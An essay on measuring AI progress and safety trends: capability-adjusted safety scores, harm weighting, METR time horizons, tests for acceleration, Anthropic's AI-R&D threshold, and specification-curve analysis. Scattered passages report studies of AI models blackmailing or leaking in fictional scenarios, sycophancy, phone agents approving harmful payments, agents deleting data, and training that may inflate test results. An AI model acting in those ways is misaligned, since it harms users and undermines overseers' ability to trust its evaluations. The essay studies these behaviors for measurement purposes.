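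The inverse link with sycophancy may have been temporary. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that in Google's Gemini 2.5 generation, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than Flash (1.94 against 1.71). In generation 3.0, Pro was slightly less sycophantic (1.46 against 1.53). This is only one family of models, but it shows that a 2024 correlation is a poor basis for adjusting 2026 scores.

The choice of models can also affect the correlation between safety and capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation between this rate and capability was −0.44 across 21 models and −0.16 across 40, though the difference could be due to chance.

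### Two ways to adjust

An analyst can compare models of equal capability, or can predict each model's safety score from its capability and see what is left over. Suppose a developer has these results:

| | Capability index | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's large model | 130 | 60 |
| This year's small model | 130 | 69 |
| This year's large model | 150 | 75 |

The large models' safety scores differ by 15 points. Comparing the two models that score 130 on the capability index gives a safety gain of 9 points, which capability, as the index measures it, can't explain.

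For the regression, suppose that among last year's models, each extra point on the index was associated with 0.4 more points of safety. The new large model's predicted safety score is then 60 + 0.4 × 20 = 68. It scored 75, which is 7 points above the prediction.

The regression has to use models from a single period or include their release dates. A line through last year's large model and this year's would have a slope of 0.75 and leave no residual, because the slope would include the effect of everything that changed during the year, including the safety work. Even a line fitted only to last year's models has to be extrapolated if none of them scored as high as 150. Comparing models of equal capability avoids extrapolation, but it isn't possible when a new model is more capable than every older one.

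Both methods also depend on the capability measure. Wang and colleagues adjusted for MMLU and GPQA, which test knowledge rather than skill with tools, so the adjusted safety scores may still partly reflect capability. After the adjustment, the developer still accounted for roughly a third of the variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and over half in resisting jailbreaks. This suggests that developers' choices affect safety, although the study included only a few models from most developers.

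The cleanest comparison is between two copies of the same model, one with a safety method and one without. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will consistently compare models this way, because it is so easy to raise a popular safety score by raising capability.

Developers often report trends without any adjustment. *Alignment is not solved*, a post by an alignment researcher at Anthropic, reports large improvements during 2025 in automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving, and attributes them to simple, targeted training. Blackmail-type misbehavior fell to essentially zero in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there, after Anthropic had added training data aimed at it. Capability probably doesn't explain that fall, given the weak or negative correlations above. But training on similar scenarios could have improved the test results more than behavior elsewhere.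 *There are two distinct safety problems with handing off alignment research* disputes that current systems are well aligned at all, which could be true even if the trend is real.

### Harmless because it can't act

Low capability can also make a model look safe. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight phone-operating AI agents at moments when the next tap could do harm, such as by approving a payment. The paper separated safe actions from unsafe ones and from failures to do anything useful.

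| | AutoGLM 9B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 19.0% | 57.9% |
| Unsafe action | 9.5% | 7.9% |
| Nothing useful | 71.5% | 34.2% |
| Safe share of relevant actions | 66.7% | 88.0% |

The two agents' unsafe-action rates are close, but AutoGLM mostly avoided harm by failing to act. If it took relevant actions as often as Opus 4.6, with the same share of them unsafe as before, its unsafe-action rate would rise from 9.5% to about 22%. Across the eight agents, general phone skill correlated at 0.91 with the rate of relevant actions but only 0.24 with the share of those actions that were safe. The safe share is therefore a better measure of judgment, though the unsafe-action rate is closer to what a user would experience.

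### Does the adjustment remove real safety?

Critics of capability adjustment can object that it leaves out a real benefit. If better medical knowledge prevents dangerous advice, the patients it protects are just as safe as those protected by safety training. In the example above, a user of the large model gets the full 15 points of improvement, not 7.

The adjusted figure shows roughly what safety work added, which the raw score can't. I expect most users to need the raw score and most funders to need the adjusted one.

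Greater capability can also make a failing such as sycophancy worse. In that case, safety work that holds the raw score steady has offset the effect of capability, but only the adjusted score shows this.

A related approach fixes the level of safety and tracks the effort needed to reach it. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) models this effort as proportional to N^α, where N is a model's size or capability. For one family of small text classifiers, the compute needed to bring attack success below 10% grew as N^0.60, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much. Safety training would therefore take a shrinking share of a compute budget that grew in proportion to model size. In a pilot on Qwen2.5 language models, the exponent was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky stated dispositions. The data were insufficient to determine whether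 sycophancy gets relatively easier or harder to correct. Canale makes no claim about current leading models.

### Weighting misbehavior by possible harm

Adjusting a safety score for capability helps estimate how much of an improvement came from safety work. Someone worried about the consequences of misbehavior may want to adjust in the opposite direction, because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 simply because only GPT-5 can help design weapons.

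Fogelson and colleagues, whose theorems on converging metrics came up earlier, suggest measuring expected harm as

H = ε·r^t,

where ε is the share of tasks on which the model misbehaves in year t, and r is the factor by which the harm per case grows each year. Suppose misbehavior halves every year while the harm per case triples.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases per 100 tasks | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
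| Harm per case | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |
| Expected harm per 100 tasks | 8 | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40.5 |

Expected harm rises 50% a year (3 × 0.5 = 1.5), so after four years it is about five times as high, even though misbehavior is a sixteenth as common.

In April 2026, Anthropic described a similar combination in Claude Mythos Preview, which it called its best-aligned model so far, but also more capable than any earlier one and used more autonomously. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the company also considered it the model with the greatest alignment-related risk, and compared it to a seasoned mountain guide who can put clients in more danger than a careless novice. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) likewise argues that alignment is improving across the field, but not by enough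 to match the higher stakes.

The conclusion depends on r, which none of these sources estimates. In the example, expected harm falls by 68% over four years if r is 1.5 and stays level if r is 2. A critic can fairly object that an analyst could choose r to get any trend. Tying r to something measurable helps only a little. If harm grew in proportion to time horizons, which grow about tenfold a year according to METR's newer estimate, r would be 10. But r might be close to 1 for a model that does the same job with the same permissions every year.

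The most useful figure to publish is the break-even value, which is how much the average harm per case would have to grow to cancel out the drop in misbehavior. If the rate of misbehavior per task has halved, expected harm per task has fallen unless the average harm per case has at least doubled. Readers can then judge whether an increase that large is plausible for their own use.

Testers can also grade the severity of the failures they observe. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the probability of a violation by the average severity of violations, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high. If violations fall from 8% to 4% of tasks while their average severity rises from 0.25 to 0.75, the measured risk rises from 0.02 to 0.03, again by 50%. This replaces an assumed r with evidence, but the scale stops at 1, so the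 measured risk doesn't change when failures go from high severity to catastrophic. Severity-weighted scoring is rare, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), which reviews 40 benchmarks of agents' behavior.

### Failures in longer runs

As agents take on longer tasks, failure rates per hour of work and per completed task can diverge from the rate per run, as the rate per action does. Suppose an agent deletes something it shouldn't in one of every 100 runs, both when runs last ten minutes and, a few years later, when they last ten hours. Suppose it completes 90 of every 100 short tasks and 50 of every 100 long ones. The rate per run stays the same, but deletions per hour fall by a factor of 60, while deletions per completed task rise from one per 90 to one per 50.

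| | Ten-minute runs | Ten-hour runs |
|---|---|---|
| Total work in 100 runs | 16.7 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Failures per 100 runs | 1 | 1 |
| Failures per 100 hours of work | 6 | 0.1 |
| Failures per 100 completed tasks | 1.1 | 2 |

The rate of safety failures has stayed the same per run, fallen by a factor of 60 per hour, and risen by 80% per completed task. The hourly improvement is real, because at the old hourly rate, 45% of ten-hour runs would include a failure.

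Whether that improvement makes users safer depends on how much damage each failure does. If a failure spoils only the step in which it happens, the hourly rate is the right measure. If it ruins the whole run, each failure now destroys ten hours of work instead of ten minutes. Users then lose 1% of their work in both periods, as the rate per run shows. The rate per completed task suits a buyer who pays for finished work and wants to know how many failures come with it.

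Rabanser and colleagues cite an hourly rate from aviation, the US regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. That target specifies both the severity of the error and the unit of exposure, and an hourly rate for AI agents should do the same. It should also specify whether the hours are the agent's running time or the time a person would need for the same work, because agents usually work faster than people. If an agent finishes ten hours of human work in two, its failure rate per hour of running time is five times its rate per hour of human work, and the gap will widen as agents get faster.

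## Choosing the period, the models and the reference trend

The growth rate of capability or failures also depends on which dates and models go into the calculation. METR's January 2026 update gives three doubling times for its time horizons, depending on when the trend starts. The last column below extends each trend for two years from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours.

| Trend starts in | Doubling time | Yearly growth | Horizon two years later |
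|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 250 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 1,600 hours |

In 40-hour weeks, the forecasts range from less than two weeks of work to about nine months.

Moving the start date by only a few months can change the estimated trend a lot. The March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4 have almost the same horizon (3.5 and 3.6 minutes). A line from the March version to Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of 151 days, while a line from the November version gives 116 days. The second line is steeper because it leaves out eight months in which GPT-4 hardly improved.

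### Long and short windows

Long windows give more precise estimates. If n models are spread evenly over L years and scatter around the true trend with a standard deviation of s, the standard error of the slope is about

s√12 / (L√n).

A longer window usually also contains more models, so doubling its length cuts the error in the estimated pace by a factor of about 2.8. Suppose six models come out each year, the true pace is three doublings a year, and horizons scatter around the trend by half a doubling. With four years of data, the estimate will usually fall within 0.2 doublings a year of the true pace. With one year, it could easily fall anywhere between 1.6 and 4.4 doublings a year, which corresponds to doubling times between 7.5 and 2.7 months.

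A short window is better if the pace has really changed, because a single line fitted to the data from before and after the change describes neither period well. The analyst should have a reason for the break that doesn't come from the chart, such as the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. An analyst who tries ten start dates and reports the steepest line will often find an acceleration even when the differences between the lines are only noise.

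*I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* compares a straight line with a line that bends once, using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes each extra adjustable number. With 20 models, the criterion favors the bent line only if it cuts the average squared error by at least 26%. It favored the bent line on METR's data. The post then repeats the comparison thousands of times, each time deleting a random fifth of the data points, to check that the result didn't depend on a few models. The bend seems to describe METR's results accurately, but the post acknowledges that METR's methods could have produced it.

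### Which models count

Analysts who follow the frontier often plot only models that set a new record. This is reasonable because weaker models don't show what is possible, but which models set records depends partly on luck. On Epoch AI's capability index, successive records from September 2024 to February 2025 were 132.7, 134.3, 135.2 and 135.8. The second record's uncertainty range, 129.9 to 138.7, was wider than the gap between the first and last records. The pace calculated from neighboring records was 21 points a year between September and October, but 4 points a year between December and February.

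Testing more models also raises the record score. If ten equally good models are each measured with a random error of about 2 points, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average. With two models, it will be about 1 point too high.

An industry's record score can accelerate even if no company's progress does. Suppose one company's models start at 140 and gain 10 points a year, while a rival's start at 130 and gain 20. The record rises by 10 points in the first year, then by 20 a year once the rival takes the lead. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes a similar effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue has grown 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. As Anthropic's share rose, growth in the combined total went from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualized 8-fold in 2026. The industry did speed up, but a forecaster shouldn't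 project its growth rate to rise above the fastest company's own rate.

Using only the main numbered releases avoids counting every minor variant, but it lets companies' naming decisions shape the trend. Another option is to record the best score available on each day. This stops a cluster of releases from dominating the fit, but more frequent releases can still look like faster progress. Suppose a company's internal ability rises steadily by 12 points a year. If it releases one model a year, the best public model is on average six months, or 6 points, behind. If it switches to monthly releases, the average delay falls to half a month, or 0.5 points. The average daily score therefore rises by 17.5 points in the year of the switch, although the company is still improving by 12 points a year. Drawing a straight line between successive records, instead of holding the score flat until the next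 release, largely removes this effect.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

For its April 2026 study, which found acceleration on three metrics but not on WeirdML V2, Epoch AI prepared the data in all four of these ways: record-setters, named releases, daily best scores and daily scores interpolated between records. It fitted eight curves to each version: a straight line, a line that could bend once, a pair of separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and five curves that could bend upward. The most extreme of those five was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

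The analysts fitted each curve to the early data only, measured how well it predicted later results, then added the next observation and repeated this. They judged the curves mainly by their prediction error over the following six months. They also checked whether the ranking of the curves would change if they dropped any single model, or any continuous tenth of the daily data.

On the three accelerating metrics, the pair of separate lines did best overall. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Several upward curves also did well on individual metrics, so the results don't establish a precise growth rate. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. These conclusions held for all four versions of the data.

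Testing on later data is a tougher check than measuring fit, because a curve fitted to noise tends to predict badly. But the analysts already knew about reasoning models when they chose the curves, which favored the pair of lines. A forecaster in 2023 wouldn't have had that knowledge. Epoch AI also notes that developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computing per answer in the same few months, so the study is better evidence of when progress sped up than of why. As the study warns, progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without automatic checks.

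A one-time jump, unlike a faster pace, doesn't raise the yearly gains that follow. If a score normally gains 10 points a year and jumps once by an extra 10 during a two-year window, its average gain over the window is 15 points a year. A forecaster who extends that average will overestimate each later year's gain by 5 points.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview introduced the AECI, a version of Epoch AI's index that uses mostly internal benchmarks. Anthropic fitted a line with one bend to the scores of its record-setting models. The rate of progress, measured by the line's slope, was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as high after the bend as before it, depending on which of three earlier models marked the bend.

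*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes at both ends of that range. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) made two more comparisons in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, using scores they read off Anthropic's chart.

| Calculation | Earlier pace (points a year) | Later pace | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, bend at Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Anthropic, bend at Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |
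| Anterola and colleagues, from Opus 4.5 | 16.4 | 43.6 | 2.7 |
| Anterola and colleagues, from Opus 4.6 | 16.4 | 53.9 | 3.3 |

The earlier paces are nearly equal, so almost all the variation comes from the later ones, which are based on only two or three models. In the last row, Mythos is 9 points above Opus 4.6, which came out 61 days earlier. The ratio would have been 2.2 if Anthropic had announced Mythos 30 days later, and 6.5 if it had announced it 30 days earlier.

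Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos. According to a statement quoted in the comments on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 points above the old trend, compared with 5.8 for Mythos. At the old pace of 13.6 points a year, Mythos was about five months ahead of the trend and Opus 4.7 less than one month. Opus 4.7 didn't affect the slope ratio, which counts only models that set a record. Counting only those models is right for tracking Anthropic's best model, but the ratio alone was weak evidence that the whole company had sped up.

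### Anthropic's threshold and METR's assessment

The April 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy, which Anterola and colleagues quote, has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects progress at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions, and automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Doubling means two years of normal progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in a year, not 18-fold.

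Anthropic concluded that Mythos didn't meet this threshold. The people who made the identified advances said AI hadn't helped them significantly. Staff estimated that Mythos made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double overall progress, partly because researchers still need computing power to test their ideas.

By August, Anthropic was reporting that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of Anthropic's report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold.

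That review was part of a broader investigation, for which METR had eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results. Since October 2025, Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that the rate of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it wouldn't be surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3.

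The choice of models again changed the estimate, which fell to 1.4 when other developers' models were included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than others do. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, the data could still be read as a single step at Mythos, but the internal models make that reading much harder to defend.

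News accounts described METR's 19-month reference period imprecisely. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) compares the new pace with that of "a year ago", and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compares it with that of the previous twelve months. If Anthropic's models had gained 14 points a year in the first seven months of the reference period and 18 points a year in the last twelve, a new pace 1.9 times the average for the whole period would be only 1.7 times the pace of the last twelve months.

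Nearly all of the reference period also came after April 2024, when Epoch AI's index began rising 90% faster. The current pace could be about 3.6 times the pace before April 2024 (1.9 × 1.9). This figure is rough because one ratio covers the whole industry and the other covers Anthropic.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. AI's share affects how close Anthropic is to its threshold. If the pace has risen to 1.9 times the historical one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.18 times the historical one, and the current pace is 1.6 times that. The April policy compares current progress with what Anthropic would have achieved without AI. According to Cotra, the July version compares it with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much,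 which is closer to a comparison with the historical pace.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public evidence that Anthropic's progress has accelerated is fairly good, but the evidence that it has doubled is weaker, and the evidence about the cause is the weakest.

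Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had crossed it. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. The policy allows that, so the announcement isn't a measurement of doubled progress.

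### Fixed and moving references

Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold for all AI companies: progress at least five times as fast as the reference trend over at least three months. They argue that the reference must cover a fixed period. Otherwise, steady acceleration raises the reference along with the current pace, and the pace may never reach the threshold.

Suppose models gain 10 points in one year and the yearly gain then grows by 40% every year.

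| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 10 | 14 | 19.6 | 27.4 | 38.4 | 53.8 | 75.3 |
| Relative to year 0 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.96 | 2.74 | 3.84 | 5.38 | 7.53 |
| Relative to the previous year | | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Relative to the previous three years' average | | | | 1.89 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 1.89 |

With year 0 as the reference, progress passes a twofold threshold in year 3 and a fivefold threshold in year 5. If the reference is a three-year moving average instead, progress never passes either threshold, even though models eventually gain more in one year than in the first three years combined.

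A moving reference is still useful for checking whether progress is speeding up now. If the pace doubles once and stays there, the ratio to a fixed reference stays at 2, while the ratio to a moving one returns to 1. A regulator concerned with how fast new risks arrive needs the fixed reference, because the faster pace continues to leave less time to prepare.

The fixed period also has to be chosen sensibly, because if progress was unusually slow then, a return to normal will look like acceleration. METR raises this possibility about its own reference period. Anterola and colleagues consider 2018–2024, which Anthropic's policy formerly used, and 2024 alone, as in OpenAI's policy. The reference slope is more precise over the longer period but probably higher over the shorter one. Analysts should fix the dates rather than the slope, so that when an index is recalculated and old models' scores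 change, the slope can be recalculated over the same dates.

The fivefold threshold also misses long accelerations that stay below it. Anterola and colleagues derive it by showing that three months at five times the trend adds twelve months of extra progress, as much as a year at twice the trend. But a company that improves at four times the trend gains 36 extra months of progress every year and never crosses the threshold. A limit on accumulated extra progress would catch both a short burst and a long, slower acceleration.

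### Joining old and new versions of a benchmark

A fixed reference is useful only if old and new scores are comparable. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on its new task suite, partly because some older models were no longer available. It therefore calculated its 196-day doubling time since 2019 from old-suite horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and new-suite horizons for later models.

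Joining results from two versions of a test can make a trend appear to accelerate. Suppose the new version halves the measured horizon of the only model tested on both.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 1 minute | 8 minutes | |
| New version | | 4 minutes | 64 minutes |
| Joined without adjustment | 1 minute | 4 minutes | 64 minutes |
| Joined after halving old results | 0.5 minutes | 4 minutes | 64 minutes |

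The pace rises from three doublings a year to four with the adjustment, but appears to rise from two to four without it.

The adjustment assumes that the new version would have halved every old model's horizon. This is risky because METR's new suite lowered GPT-4's horizon but raised GPT-5's. A correction based on GPT-4 might be reasonable for GPT-3.5 but would be little more than a guess for GPT-2. METR made no adjustment, and its combined trend fitted a straight line slightly less well than the old one did. An artificial step where the old and new results meet could be one reason.

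Later start dates give faster growth even on the old suite alone, so the join doesn't explain the pattern. The doubling times on that suite are 196 days from 2019, 165 from 2023 and 109 from 2024.

METR also changed its testing software along with its tasks. To separate the two effects, it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes with the new software, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. On the new tasks, METR ran three models with both versions of the software, and each model's horizon was nearly the same with either one, so most of the change in the trend probably came from the tasks.

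## Testing whether a trend survives other reasonable choices

Even a carefully computed trend can disappear when a critic changes the scale or the start date. The best defense is to compute the trend under every specification that a reasonable critic might have chosen, and to publish all the answers. This takes seven steps:

1. State the claim and the decision it serves.
2. Publish the raw numerators and denominators.
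3. List the defensible specifications before looking at the results.
4. Compute all of them.
5. Find the choice that moves the answer most.
6. Test the trend on later data.
7. Report the range of answers and what would reverse the conclusion.

Suppose a company releases a new AI agent every six months. It tests each agent five times on the same 200 tasks, for 1,000 test runs per agent, and also counts the runs that customers start.

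| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release month | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| Successes in 1,000 test runs | 200 | 350 | 550 | 720 | 840 |
| Misbehavior in 1,000 test runs | 40 | 36 | 30 | 27 | 24 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.50 | $0.60 | $1.20 | $3 | $6 |
| Customer runs | 1 million | 2 million | 5 million | 12 million | 30 million |

### Claims, decisions and counts

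The company wants to announce that its agents are improving faster than ever, getting cheaper and becoming safer. Nobody can check those claims until "faster", "cheaper" and "safer" have units, and the right units depend on the decision someone is making. An investor estimating when agents will finish nearly every task needs the pace of improvement, while a customer who pays for finished work needs the cost per success. A customer choosing between two models needs the amount of misbehavior per run, but an insurer that covers all the damage needs the total amount of misbehavior.

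Publishing counts, rather than only a summary like "40% safer", lets readers change the denominator and judge the role of chance. Misbehavior fell from 40 runs in 1,000 to 24, a drop of 40%. With counts this small, the 95% confidence interval for that drop is about 1% to 64%, even if all the runs are independent. The three models in between strengthen the evidence, because chance alone would produce a trend this clear only about 2% of the time.

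### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

The third and fourth steps come from psychology. Steegen et al. (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, re-examined a study that reported that fertility during the menstrual cycle affects how religious women are, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. The original researchers had made five debatable choices when preparing their data, such as which days of the cycle to count as fertile. Steegen et al. listed the reasonable options for each choice, which gave 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. They removed 60 that were inconsistent. The published effect was statistically significant (p = 0.012), but only 7 of the remaining 120 combinations gave a significant result.

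They call this a multiverse analysis, and it can also show which choice matters. In a second sample, the effect on social attitudes was almost always significant if women who ticked "dating or involved with only one partner" counted as single, and not significant if they counted as being in a relationship. A clearer survey question would have made that choice unnecessary.

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) developed a similar method in *Specification curve analysis*. The analyst lists the specifications that fit the theory, are statistically valid and don't duplicate one another, then plots the results from lowest to highest and marks the choices behind each one underneath. Finally, the analyst tests whether the whole set of results could have arisen by chance. Their 2015 working paper, *Specification Curve*, applies this method to a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more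 people. Across 1,728 specifications, the estimates ranged from one death fewer to 12 more. Most were positive, but only 37 were statistically significant. To simulate the results if names had no effect, the researchers shuffled the names among the storms and reran every specification.

Shuffling release dates among AI models simulates a world without progress. Hardly anyone doubts that AI has improved, so this would be the wrong test for most trend claims. To test a claim of acceleration, for example, the data have to be compared with what steady progress would produce.

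Both methods work best when the analyst fixes the list of choices in advance. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, usually covers a single analysis. Steegen et al. point out that this stops researchers from choosing an analysis after they see the results, but leaves the other reasonable choices untested. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest preregistering the whole set.

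That is difficult with AI benchmarks because analysts have usually seen the scores already. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) calls it a persistent challenge to define "reasonable" specifications without rationalizing them after the fact. Borrowing options from earlier work is a partial solution. Steegen et al. took theirs from the original researchers' other papers where they could. Someone studying AI trends could use the start dates and scales that other groups published before the latest models came out.

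### Do poor specifications hide good ones?

The main criticism of these methods is that bad specifications can outnumber good ones. Five choices with two options each give 32 combinations. If one option is clearly better for each choice, only one combination uses all the better options.

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, simulated data in which inflammation increased depression, with a standardized effect of 0.20. They first combined every option, including weak measures of inflammation and unsuitable control variables. The 1,216 resulting estimates had a median of 0.01, so a reader would probably conclude that there was no effect. They then kept only the options they could justify. Whether to control for fatigue depended on a causal question that the data couldn't answer, so they made two separate sets of six specifications. All six estimates were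 between 0.14 and 0.16 in the set that matched the true causes, and close to zero in the other.

In an even more extreme example from AI, Ho and colleagues note that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Treating that as a monthly rate of algorithmic progress would imply a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, per year. That calculation doesn't belong in any set of reasonable specifications.

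Defenders reply that the method never required poor specifications. Simonsohn and colleagues exclude any that are clearly inferior, and say that a specification curve will make debates about the right analysis easier rather than end them. A stronger reply is that researchers may disagree about which specifications are inferior. After the sociologist Katrin Auspurg criticized a large political science multiverse for including unjustified models, Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) answered in *Reply to Auspurg* that researchers regularly disagree about theory and measurement. Narrowing the set of models first can therefore leave out the disagreements that the analysis should explore.

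A long list doesn't settle such disagreements either. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman describe two teams that ran specification curves on the same three data sets about teenagers and digital technology. One team concluded that any link with well-being was small, while the other found a substantial negative link between social media use and girls' well-being.

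Del Giudice and Gangestad are right that pooling unequal specifications can hide a real effect, but their remedy requires knowledge that researchers often lack. In their simulation, theory alone wasn't enough to identify the right set of six. The best compromise is to exclude only specifications that nobody would defend, and to report results separately wherever a choice changes the question being asked.

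### Ten answers about the same five models

The company now computes its results.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 20% | 35% | 55% | 72% | 84% |
| Gain in percentage points | | 15 | 20 | 17 | 12 |
| Gain in log-odds | | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Cut in error rate | | 19% | 31% | 38% | 43% |
| Cost per success | $2.50 | $1.71 | $2.18 | $4.17 | $7.14 |
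| Misbehavior per 100 successes | 20 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Estimated total cases | 40,000 | 72,000 | 150,000 | 324,000 | 720,000 |

The gains in points grow and then shrink. The log-odds rise almost steadily, and each model removes a larger share of the remaining errors than the one before.

To test whether improvement sped up, the company divides the pace in the second year by the pace before it, so a ratio above 1 means acceleration. It lists three scales and two start dates. It also lists two ceilings, since up to 5% of the tasks may be impossible. Two of the resulting 12 combinations are duplicates, because the ceiling doesn't affect a ratio of gains in points.

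| Scale | Ceiling | Start at month 0 | Start at month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 100% or 95% | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Log-odds | 100% | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Log-odds | 95% | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Logarithm of error rate | 100% | 1.80 | 1.41 |
| Logarithm of error rate | 95% | 2.05 | 1.59 |

Five of the ten ratios show an acceleration, one shows no change and four show a slowdown. Someone who reported only one ratio could claim that the rate of progress had doubled or that it had fallen by more than a quarter.

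Those counts are not probabilities. Rohrer and colleagues discuss an "illusion of probability", in which readers assume the most frequent result is the most likely to be correct. Suppose the company added human-normalized scores with three different human baselines. Each is a straight-line rescaling of the percentage score, so it would give the same ratios as the first row. The share of specifications showing a slowdown would rise from 4 in 10 to 10 in 16, even though the new scores add no information.

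### The choice that matters most

The choice of scale affects the result far more than the choice of start date or ceiling. The ratios are all below 1 in points, all well above 1 in error rates, and between 0.89 and 1.05 in log-odds.

The three scales also measure different things, so the company shouldn't average them. A customer who values every finished task equally gains fewer extra tasks each year than before, while one who loses money on each mistake sees mistakes disappear at a faster rate. The choice of ceiling is different because the company can settle it by checking which tasks are possible.

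The start date has little effect on the other two claims.

| Change up to Model 5 | From Model 1 | From Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per success | 2.9 times as high | 4.2 times as high |
| Misbehavior per run | −40% | −33% |
| Misbehavior per success | −86% | −72% |
| Total cases | 18 times as many | 10 times as many |

The choice of denominator matters most here. Misbehavior per success fell sevenfold from Model 1 to Model 5, but more of that drop came from a higher success rate (a factor of 4.2) than from less frequent misbehavior (a factor of 1.7). Total misbehavior still rose because use grew 30-fold.

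A published result may depend heavily on a choice buried in the details of its method. Ho and colleagues' estimate of a sixfold yearly saving in training compute, for example, depends on measuring the effect of extra compute within model families. Measuring it across all models gave 2.7-fold, and a single regression on compute and release date gave about 20-fold. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) found that claims about which training algorithms work best were highly sensitive to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model.

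### Checks specific to AI

If the company fits a line to the log-odds, the slope is 1.53 a year. Removing any one of the five models leaves it between 1.51 and 1.56, so no single release is responsible for the trend. In similar checks of METR's time horizons, a few tasks had a much larger effect on the results for the newest models.

Dropping random benchmarks shows whether one of them dominates an index, but it won't reveal a bias that most of them share. To look for such a bias, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks on which major developers had published results with benchmarks on which they hadn't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, which is less than three months of progress at the frontier. Random splits often produced differences nearly as large, so the test found no clear evidence that developers were tuning their models to the benchmarks they report, though it can't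 rule out a modest effect.

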